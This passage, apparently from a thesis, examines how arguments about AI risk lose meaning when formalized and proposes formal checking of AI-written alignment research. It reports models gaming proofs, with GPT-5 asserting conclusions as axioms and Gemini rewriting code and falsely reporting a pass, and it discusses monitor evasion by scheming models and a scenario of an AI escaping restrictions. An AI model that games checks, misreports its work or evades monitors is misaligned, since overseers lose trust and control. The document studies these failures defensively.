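In *AMTAIR*, Valentin Meyer outlines a better test but leaves it to future work. Five to ten experts in AI safety and formal modelling would learn the same notation, map the same text separately and write down their reasons. Researchers would compare the maps by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. They would also compare the maps' probabilities and check whether the maps favour the same policies. The experts would then discuss their differences to separate mistakes from reasonable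 choices.

The text should be ordinary prose about AI risk, without a diagram or numbered premises for the experts to copy. The experts should also supply missing premises and write formulas, since the annotation studies suggest that agreement is lowest where the text leaves the most unstated. Researchers could then run the same solver on every version and count how often the verdict changes. In the example with four claims, a difference of one arrow reversed the verdict.

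A smaller version of the experiment would need no new annotation. PEEL's two students have already separately reconstructed the arguments in the same 30 summaries, and Koçak and colleagues could compare the results. The comparison would measure agreement only on material that remains in the summaries, but it would give the first agreement figure for AI risk arguments whose procedure is known.

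## What formalization leaves out

Two analysts who agree on a reconstruction may have left out the same parts of the text. Some omissions are easy to see, such as a missing "may". Others come from the formal language, in which a predicate is either true or false of each thing, even when the author's word doesn't settle whether it applies.

### Open texture

In *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a feature of words that he called open texture. Suppose we find a cat next door, and it later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether the animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because we have never needed an answer. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines the term more exactly. A predicate has open texture if there could be an object for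 which neither established use nor the facts determine whether the predicate applies.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it inconsistently, and a more accurate rule could fix that. "Gold" has open texture because, although we use it consistently, somebody might discover a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. A rule for that substance would still leave other possibilities open. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. A translator formalizing an argument has a problem with meaning, which can remain even when we know all the facts.

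In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert writes that Waismann thought mathematical concepts were closed, unlike concepts such as "cat". An analyst who puts an argument about AI into first-order logic treats the argument's concepts as closed too.

H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one. The people who made the rule preferred quiet to traffic, but never considered whether they also preferred quiet to children's fun. Hart thinks we have to make that choice when the case arises. If we fix the meaning of "vehicle" beforehand, we settle such cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

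Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different things, and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. Both can cause trouble for a translator. With the giant cat, our use of the word doesn't settle whether it applies. With the toy car, the purpose of the rule is also unsettled.

Purpose may matter even in cases that look clear. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses an example from Hart's critic Lon Fuller, in which a working military truck serves as a memorial in a park. The truck would ordinarily be called a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that a rule against vehicles in the park excluded it. Similarly, a program that plays a war game seeks power over the whole board, but nobody would count it as evidence for Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking.

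### Words we normally use about people

Open texture can appear when features that normally occur together no longer do. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of "mother". The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, but now they can be different people. Words such as "goal" and "deception" were first used to describe people, and an AI system can have some of the features that usually occur together in people without having the others.

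| Word | What usually goes together in people | A case where it comes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Planning for something and continuing to want it | A model plans skilfully for whatever the user asks, then keeps no aim of its own. |
| Deception | Saying something false, knowing it is false and meaning to mislead | A model has learned to make false statements that its graders like, but nothing inside it marks them as false. |
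| Aligned | Giving people what they want and leaving them to decide what that is | A system changes what its users want and then supplies it. |

The last case may already exist. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research suggesting that social media recommendation systems may shift users' preferences, perhaps making users easier to predict.

### A borderline case of power-seeking

Suppose an AI system that fits Carlsmith's description of an APS system runs the computers for a chain of hospitals. Its developers trained it to prevent outages. It rents far more servers than it needs and moves patient records to machines that only it can manage, because outages are rarer there. It correctly predicts that this will make it very hard to replace, but the prediction has no effect on its decisions. It never resists an instruction.

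Suppose an AI system is trying to prevent outages and, as a side effect, knowingly gains a great deal of control that nobody meant to give it. We could know everything about how the system works and still have to decide whether it is seeking power in an unintended way. The ordinary meaning of "seeks power" does not settle the question, but a formula that applies the predicate SeeksPower to the system must be either true or false.

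Whether the hospital system counts as seeking power affects which premise looks weak. In the simple translation of Carlsmith's fifth premise, humanity is disempowered if any deployed APS system seeks power. If the hospital system counts, this premise is hard to believe, because it would mean that one overcautious hospital computer is enough to disempower humanity. If it doesn't count, the fifth premise is more plausible, but the hospital system no longer supports the fourth premise, that some deployed systems seek power. The argument is valid either way. A critic of the fifth premise may therefore be objecting to the translator's decision rather than to one Carlsmith made.

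Adding a rule that side effects don't count as seeking power wouldn't settle whether a group of systems seeks power. Suppose developers keep copying whichever systems are hardest to replace, until such systems run most of the economy. None of them is trying to gain control, but the process as a whole favours those that gain it.

Some words are safer to define in advance than others. Hart contrasts a rule against killing, which has few exceptions, with the duty to take reasonable care, which courts have to interpret case by case. "Human extinction" is more like "killing", so it is safer to define in advance than "aligned", which is more like "reasonable care".

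Even if researchers discovered exactly how the hospital system plans, whether to call that "power-seeking" would still depend on what we wanted the term for. Shapiro and Roberts report that many philosophers expect science to settle the boundaries of terms like "gold", which chemists now define by atomic number. But they also point out that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have reason to group them with oranges.

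### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that replacing loose concepts with precise ones could be progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1950 definition of explication as turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The new concept should be precise, similar enough to the old one to replace it for the purpose at hand, fruitful (it lets us state general laws), and as simple as the other requirements allow. For example, when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish matched the older use of the word less closely but supported more generalisations.

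According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap's foremost aim was to reshape the concepts people use to gain knowledge and arrange their lives. On this view, a translator who makes a decision about the hospital system may be improving the concept of power-seeking. Carlsmith did something similar when he replaced looser terms for advanced AI with "APS system" and listed the properties such a system must have. His definition is in ordinary English, but it can still count as an explication, since Brun (2016) notes that Carnap did not think explication always needs formal methods.

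Brun also points out that Carnap explained how to explicate a single concept but not a whole system of concepts. Formalizing arguments about AI risk requires explicating a system, because their terms depend on each other. If we narrow "power" in the premise about power-seeking, we have to check that "disempowerment" in the next premise still refers to the same kind of power.

The main objection to explication is that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* describes a revival of the dispute, in which Patrick Maher has defended explication against Strawson in a series of articles.

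Suppose a formalizer defines Aligned(x) as "x has passed all its developer's safety tests". This definition is precise and simple, but it leaves out how the system will behave after the tests, which people also want to know when they ask whether an AI system is aligned.

We can check whether a formal definition suits an argument by writing it out wherever the symbol appears. "Aligned AI will not try to disempower us" sounds true almost by definition, but it becomes a risky prediction if we replace "aligned AI" with "AI that has passed all its developer's safety tests". That definition is therefore a poor substitute in this argument, although it might work well in one about which companies follow the law. The same check would expose the two senses of "intelligence" that Müller and Cannon found.

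### What the hand-made map of one paper lost

The map of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper in Valentin Meyer's thesis has examples of several kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | In the paper | In the map |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Competition over AI "may go on to inhibit" international coordination. | An AI arms race "inhibits" it. |
| Feedback loop | Polarisation spreads misinformation in a "vicious cycle". | One node covers AI's influence on public opinion through social media. |
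| Analogy | Covid drew attention away from climate change, and an arms race could do the same. | An arms race diverts resources from other problems. |
| Definition | A lasting repressive regime "would constitute" an existential catastrophe. | The regime is one of the causes of existential risk. |

**Hedges and emphasis** disappear in ordinary logic. If we write the first example as ArmsRace → ¬Coordination, the formula means that an arms race rules out coordination. A logic with a symbol for "possibly" can keep the "may", but it cannot distinguish "may" from "may well". Emphasis is even harder to keep. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that some effects of competition over AI are already emerging, but call the use of AI to design pathogens "admittedly speculative". The formulas for these two claims could have the same form.

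Logic also turns "but" into "and". Meyer's example in *Discussion* says roughly that current methods might achieve alignment, but economic incentives make technical solutions look insufficient. Meyer thinks AMTAIR might extract this as two unrelated claims. A formula can join them as A ∧ B, but this is equivalent to B ∧ A. In English, the reverse order, "incentives are a problem, but current methods might work", is much more hopeful.

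A network without cycles cannot represent feedback loops. Meyer's prompt in *AMTAIR* tells the language model to capture them without using cycles, but does not explain how. According to *Bucknall Case Study*, both people who mapped the paper by hand also had trouble with its passages on feedback between AI development and geopolitics.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each extra point of polarisation adds 0.8 points of misinformation, and each extra point of misinformation adds 0.8 points of polarisation. If something raises polarisation by 10 points, the first trip around the loop adds 6.4 more, the second adds about 4.1, and the total approaches

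10 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 27.8

A network with an arrow only from polarisation to misinformation would leave the rise in polarisation at 10. Modellers can avoid this by using a separate node for each year, so that polarisation in 2027 affects misinformation in 2028, which affects polarisation in 2029. The network then has no cycles, but it needs many more nodes and probabilities.

A causal network uses arrows for both causes and definitions. The difference matters when someone uses the network to choose a policy. If a repressive regime merely caused a catastrophe, some policy might prevent the catastrophe even while the regime lasted. If the regime is itself a catastrophe, no policy can do that, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the arrow that one could.

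AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument assigns a probability of 0.95 to the step from disempowerment to catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure largely reflects how sure he is that permanent disempowerment would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe, but in the network, the remaining 0.05 becomes a chance that events will turn out well.

All four forms preserve **analogies and scenarios** poorly. The map includes the claim that an arms race would divert resources but omits the supporting comparison with Covid. An argument map could include "Covid diverted attention from climate change" as a supporting claim, and the MTAIR team assigned likelihood ratios to its analogies. Neither approach would represent how closely a pandemic resembles an arms race, which is the point a critic would question.

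*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) uses a scenario to explain the premise that restrictions will fail against a sufficiently powerful AI. The makers of a power-seeking robot draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to help it, upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer or rub out the chalk. Readers given only the premise would have to think of these escapes themselves, and would find it harder to judge whether a real safeguard is more like a chalk line or a locked room.

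### Models that are informative about extinction

Kovarik and his co-authors ask what a formal model must contain to help evaluate an argument about human extinction. Their example is an argument for the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this hypothesis the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no position on whether it is true. Because it concerns unlimited optimisation, it does not predict that any real AI system will cause extinction.

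They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has built one and expects it to land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to get there first. Alice and Bob can evaluate this argument without a model that predicts the flight accurately, but the model must represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement and the length of the journey. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for this purpose. A model with all three features can still be uninformative, for example if it leaves out the Moon's diameter.

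Kovarik and colleagues then derive a condition from each premise of the extinction argument.

| Premise | What the model needs | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify their values. | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must not be basic parts of the model. | An agent chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm". |
| An AI with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its environment. | The agent can change or dismantle almost anything. | In a virtual conference centre, most objects are inert. |
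| Extreme disruption would kill everyone. | Some outcomes represent human extinction. | In a boat-racing game, the worst outcome is a crash. |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent. | There is at least one way around restrictions, such as making copies or influencing other agents. | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft offers none of the listed ways. |

The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous theoretical result, experts must be able to find strategies for the agent and prove them nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions.

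Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyse. Experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the danger they were meant to study. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

Kovarik and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every model suitable for the question of extinction is too complex to solve. Better mathematical tools could let experts solve more models. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest that researchers might split the question into independent parts and study each in a simpler model. For example, one model could test whether agents that can copy themselves get around restrictions. Researchers would still have to argue that the separate results combine into an answer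 about extinction.

The first-order translation of Carlsmith's argument doesn't show whether its premises are true. It treats Disempowered(humanity) as a basic symbol, much like an action labelled "harm", and doesn't represent what people need to stay in control. A solver can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, since that doesn't depend on how disempowerment happens.

### Whether prose hides the same choices

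Meyer replies in *Discussion* that people simplify when they reason informally too, and that a formal model at least makes its simplifications visible. Two readers of Carlsmith might both accept that "some deployed systems will seek power" without noticing that only one of them would count the hospital system as power-seeking. They would discover the disagreement if they had to decide whether SeeksPower applies to that system.

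But leaving a choice open is different from hiding it. An author who writes "power-seeking" can wait to see which systems developers build, much as Hart would wait to decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle until somebody brings one to the park. A translator who settles the hospital case now may settle it badly. Readers may also not notice the decision, because a predicate looks the same whether the case was hard or easy.

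Readers can also detect a formal model's simplifications only from what remains in it. They can question the arrow from an arms race to diverted resources, but they cannot tell that the original argument included a comparison with Covid. Meyer writes that early results suggest formal models assess complex risks better than intuition does, but the chapter doesn't include those results.

### Linking each symbol to its source

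Many of these losses matter less if readers can go from each symbol or arrow to the passage behind it. Meyer makes a similar point about AMTAIR, whose format keeps an English description next to each node. But a description can lose information too, so each symbol or arrow has to link to the original words. In the hand-made map, for example, the description already has "inhibits" where the paper has "may go on to inhibit".

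| Loss | What a link to the passage does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges and emphasis | Lets a reader see how confident the author was | Make a solver take this into account |
| Analogies and scenarios | Lets a reader assess the comparison or story | Add it to the calculation |
| Cause or definition | Often shows which one the author meant | Correct the arrow |
| Feedback loops | Shows that the author described a loop | Correct the calculated probabilities |
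| Open texture | Shows the word the author used | Supply a decision the author never made |

To address open texture, a labelled signature could include difficult cases along with each predicate's meaning. The entry for SeeksPower would describe the hospital system and record whether the translator counted it as seeking power. A critic could then reverse that decision and check whether the premises are still believable.

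## Formal checking of conceptual alignment research written by AI

A leading plan for making very advanced AI safe is to have AI systems do most of the research. People would then have to decide which results to trust, but AI systems can write far more than people can read closely. One proposal is to require the AI systems to submit a formal version of every argument, so that a program can check the reasoning and people can concentrate on the premises.

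### Why conceptual research is hard to automate

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measurement improves. | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematical proof. | Testing whether a model trained on insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
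| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it. | Working out how a future model might deceive its developers |

Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

People have a weaker record with conceptual research than with normal science, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism show. Developers who can't tell good conceptual work from bad can't reliably train an AI to do good work, and may instead reward papers that match the reviewers' opinions.

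Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no major conceptual advances are needed to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. But somebody still has to argue that this AI is safe to use, and that argument is partly conceptual because it combines many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Carlsmith also expects that getting from there to safe superintelligence will require conceptual research.

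Mathematics and logic count as normal science in this scheme because people have strong methods for checking them. A formal checker that worked on conceptual research would therefore move some of it into an easier category.

### Errors that reviewers may miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could produce a convincing but false case that a new model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model shows about a larger one.

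People make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why mistakes by AI systems would be harder to notice. The last two columns of the table show how the proposal for formal checking applies to each reason.

| Reason | How a formal check could help | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers overlook. | Persuasive wording can't get an invalid step past a solver. | Premises and translations that merely look right |
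| AI systems make mistakes that people would not, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" when the model under test can see the name. | A solver catches any invalid step, however strange. | Mistakes that are not logical errors, like the file name |
| AI systems may use arguments that people cannot follow. | A program can check very long proofs. | Premises that use unfamiliar concepts |
| AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. | A program can find premises that several arguments share. | Shared assumptions that nobody wrote down |

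They also mention the sheer volume of AI-written research, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly.

Shared mistakes can be a large problem. Suppose that each of ten papers has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption that all ten make, that chance is at least 5%. Formal versions of the papers would help if they all used the same symbol for the assumption, because a program could then count how many papers depend on it.

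### What a checker would certify

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes a division of labour in which the program checks the answer and the human checks the question. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, but its proof takes hundreds of pages. If the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, a reader only has to check that the Lean statement means the same as Fermat's. Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all".

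Suppose an AI system argues that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A scheming model, it writes, would reveal its plans somewhere in its written reasoning. A monitoring program read 10,000 transcripts of that reasoning and flagged none of them, so the model is not scheming. If t ranges over the transcripts, the premises are:

1. Scheming → ∃t Reveals(t)
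2. ¬∃t Flagged(t)

The conclusion is ¬Scheming, and it does not follow. In one countermodel, the model is scheming, a transcript reveals this, and the monitor misses it. We need a third premise, that the monitor flags every transcript that reveals a plan:

∀t (Reveals(t) → Flagged(t))

Researchers can test this premise by planting deceptive plans in transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. If it misses any, the premise is false and the author needs a weaker argument, probably a probabilistic one. Formalizing the conceptual argument has thus made part of it testable by experiment. The experiment does not test the first premise, which is doubtful because a model capable of scheming might keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

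A solver that accepts the three premises and the conclusion certifies only that the conclusion follows from them. Reviewers must still judge whether the premises are true, whether the formulas say what the prose says, and whether the author has ignored a serious objection. (A language such as Lara, which represents objections and replies, can show which recorded objections lack an answer, but it has the same limits.)

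The proposal saves less work here than in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a very long proof. The proof about the monitor, however, takes only a few lines, and almost everything a critic could dispute is in the premises.

### A working version for simple scientific questions

Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, built a system of this kind for science outside mathematics. An AI agent proposes the assumptions it needs and proves its answer from them in Lean. A researcher then reads the assumptions and the conclusion and sends them back if they are wrong.

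Two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, were given four tasks. In one task, ten balls drawn from a box of 50 are all black, and the agent has to find the probability that the next is black too. An informal answer can leave out the assumption that nobody puts the balls back, but the Lean proof has to include it.

| Task | Lines in the full proof (Claude, GPT) | Lines a person checked (Claude, GPT) | Rounds of human review (Claude, GPT) |
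|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next ball | 363, 289 | 23, 24 | 2, 2 |
| Estimate the fish in a lake | 428, 207 | 97, 39 | 6, 2 |
| Decide when to add salt to heating water | 329, 273 | 41, 27 | 5, 5 |
| Predict how coffee cools | 115, 273 | 25, 16 | 1, 4 |

Both agents got all four tasks right, and the reviewer had to check only about 13% of the lines. Even so, seven of the eight runs took more than one round of review.

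These tasks are much easier to formalize than a typical argument about AI risk. A chemist knows what "temperature" means and which laws of cooling are reasonable. Nobody has an equally settled model of "scheming", so reviewers would probably spend longer on each line and disagree more often.

### An experiment on gaming the formalization

An AI system that has to produce a proof can make the job easier by changing what it proves. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives an example in which an early version of Gemini was asked to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

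In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, which tests reasoning over several steps. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, then either prove the conclusion, prove its negation or report that they could do neither. Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended to cheat.

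In the single-pass runs, a model wrote the translation and the proof together. Sometimes the researchers told it which answer to prove, and sometimes they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Lean compiled between 87% and 99% of the files, depending on the model and the instructions. A file can compile even when the model has given up on the proof, so that range is weak evidence of how many proofs succeeded.

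Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these runs. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and when they were free to choose the answer, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it rated 95 of them faithful. It rated a larger share unfaithful when the models had received the hint (17 of 49) than when they had not (12 of 75), though the samples are small.

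The researchers then separated translation from proof. A model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion. In a second step, it received this translation and the original English, and had to add a proof without changing anything else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, it asserted the conclusion as an axiom. GPT-5 tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof. A program can catch every such addition by comparing the axioms before and after the second step.

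DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two runs. Instead, it made mistakes in the translation, which this comparison cannot detect. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another premise connecting medals won in a place with medals won at an event held there.

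| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the premise | The US won the most medals in Tokyo. | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics. |
| What happened in the proof step | It could not prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. | The premise was already identical to the conclusion. |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |
| Did the checks notice? | Yes | No |

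DeepSeek-R1 had written in its reasoning that its reading of the premise "would make the theorem trivial", but the judge model missed the problem. A simple circularity test would have caught it, because the premise and the conclusion were the same formula.

Separating the steps did not make the answers more reliable. With the steps separated, GPT-5 gave a definite answer 90 times over three rounds to FOLIO problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", compared with 13 times when it wrote everything in a single pass and could choose its answer.

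The good results for single-pass translation offer only limited reassurance about alignment research. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge model's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed. They also found many suspicious translations by looking at wrong answers, but nobody has an answer key for arguments about AI risk. Both models always had the option of reporting failure, so an AI system whose papers reach a reader only if they pass has a stronger incentive to force a proof than they did. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, when coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples.

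### A checking procedure

The experiment suggests a procedure that makes some kinds of cheating impossible and others easier to see:

1. People approve a vocabulary, with the meaning of each symbol and some difficult cases.
2. Two translators, preferably different models, separately write the premises and the conclusion in that vocabulary. Neither learns whether a proof has succeeded.
3. A solver compares the two translations, and a person settles any difference.
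4. A prover receives the agreed formulas without the prose and tries to prove the conclusion.
5. A program checks that the axioms have not changed and that the conclusion is not among them.
6. The prover also tries to prove the negation of the conclusion, and a model finder looks for a situation in which all the premises are true.
7. People compare each formula with the prose and judge whether the premises are true.

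In the monitor example, a fixed vocabulary keeps Reveals and Flagged distinct. A translator who used Reveals in both premises would get a valid argument without the third premise, and would hide the possibility that the monitor missed something. If the other translator used Flagged, the solver would detect that the translations differ. Kim and colleagues saw similar differences between runs of the same model, where one run translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "some" and another with "every".

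In one experiment, the prover rewrote the whole file, so it could add axioms even though its instructions forbade this. Letting the prover submit only a proof is safer. In mathematics, the tool Comparator can confirm that a finished Lean file proves the statements in the original file.

If the proof fails, it is tempting to send the argument back to the translators for another try. This puts them under pressure to change the meaning. Xu and colleagues prove that even an additional check on meaning can increase the number of wrong translations that pass, because it sometimes rejects a correct translation and the revised version may be wrong. For a fixed sequence of attempts,

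missed × wrong ≤ new wrong ≤ wrong + (correct × rejected)

"Wrong" and "correct" are the numbers of wrong and correct translations that pass without the new check. "Missed" is the share of wrong translations that the check fails to catch, and "rejected" is the share of correct ones that it turns away. Suppose 60 correct and 20 wrong translations pass, and we add a judge that misses 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. Between 6 and 26 wrong translations could then pass. Reporting a failed proof as a failure avoids this risk but loses some good arguments whose first translation was poor.

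A prover can derive anything from contradictory premises, so trying to prove the negation as well as the conclusion tests for them. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises when their models proved both answers. In some, one premise is that James works in the lab, and the next implies that he does not. If the model finder in step 6 finds a model, the premises are consistent.

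A theorem can be empty even when its axioms are consistent. A lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Vietnam, includes a Lean theorem called "primes_are_odd" that applies only to primes equal to 4. Since 4 is not prime, the theorem is trivially true. An AI-written theorem about "aligned systems" would be just as empty if its definition of alignment included conditions that no system could meet. Such a theorem should therefore have to come with an example that satisfies the conditions.

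The prover may also reach the conclusion by a different route from the author's. This is fine if reviewers only want to know whether the conclusion follows, but they may also want to check the author's own reasoning. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a formal proof must meet to follow the written one. The researchers applied these conditions to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and found gaps in some of the proofs.

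### What each step costs and misses

| Step | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the vocabulary | Expert time for each new subject | A distinction that nobody has thought of |
| Translate twice and compare | Two translations and a person to settle differences | A misreading that both translators share |
| Prove the conclusion | Usually little computing, as these proofs are short | False premises |
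| Compare the axioms | Almost nothing | Any error already in the translation |
| Try the negation and look for a model | Some more computing | Premises that are consistent but unfaithful |
| Review the premises | Probably most of the expert time | A plausible but false premise, or a missing objection |

Language models can speed up the last step. *MechAlign* (2026) presents a tool that compares a mathematical claim with its Lean version on six points: the objects involved, the assumptions, the quantifiers, the numerical bounds, the conclusion and the definitions. The tool must cite both texts for each substantive judgement, so a person can look up the passages instead of rereading everything. The judgements still come from a model and can be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" with a predicate meaning that Max adores the design, and the judge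 model did not flag the error.

Researchers could measure whether the whole procedure helps. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual research, finding people who fail to notice them, and testing whether those people do better with AI help. The same test could compare reviewers who have only the prose with reviewers who also have a checked formal version. It should include mistakes in the translation as well as the prose, because a "proved" label might make reviewers less careful.

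### Mathematical alignment research

Lean is more useful for the part of alignment research that already consists of definitions and theorems, where formal proof has become much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, a 166-page paper from OpenAI would have needed 132,800 hours of human work, but OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours.

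Formal checking has worked well in research on natural latents, which are roughly variables that capture what several observations have in common. The online discussion *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* concerns a conjecture about when a random natural latent can be replaced by a deterministic one. Contributors, some using Anthropic's model Fable, lowered a constant in the result from 698 to 517, then to 96, and then to below 7. Once they had agreed on the statement, progress meant lowering a number, which is the kind of research Carlsmith considers easiest to evaluate. The last bound has a Lean proof, which verifies the mathematics but cannot establish whether natural latents will help make AI safe.

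One applicant on Manifund, a site where people fund research projects, wants to formalize more of this mathematics. The applicant would leave most of the proofs to AI but write the definitions and theorem statements by hand, having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Each file would also contain simple lemmas that should be true if the definitions are right. Most of the smaller of the two budgets goes to the applicant's salary, which is $3,000 a month, while AI subscriptions cost $200.

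Mathematical papers can also show readers which claims are proved and which are assumed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on self-improving AI systems, has tables linking each result to its Lean proof. The tables identify the statistical claims that the authors assumed rather than derived, and the examples showing that the theorems' conditions can be met.

A proof about alignment is still only as good as its definition of alignment. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses Lean to prove a standard theorem of decision theory, that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The paper then defines alignment as a relation between an agent's preferences and human values, and labels one condition "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", but Lean does not check that the label fits the condition. The Manifund applicant concedes that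 researchers do not yet have a good mathematical definition of "safe", and that a shortage of good definitions and conjectures holds back theoretical AI safety more than a shortage of proofs does.
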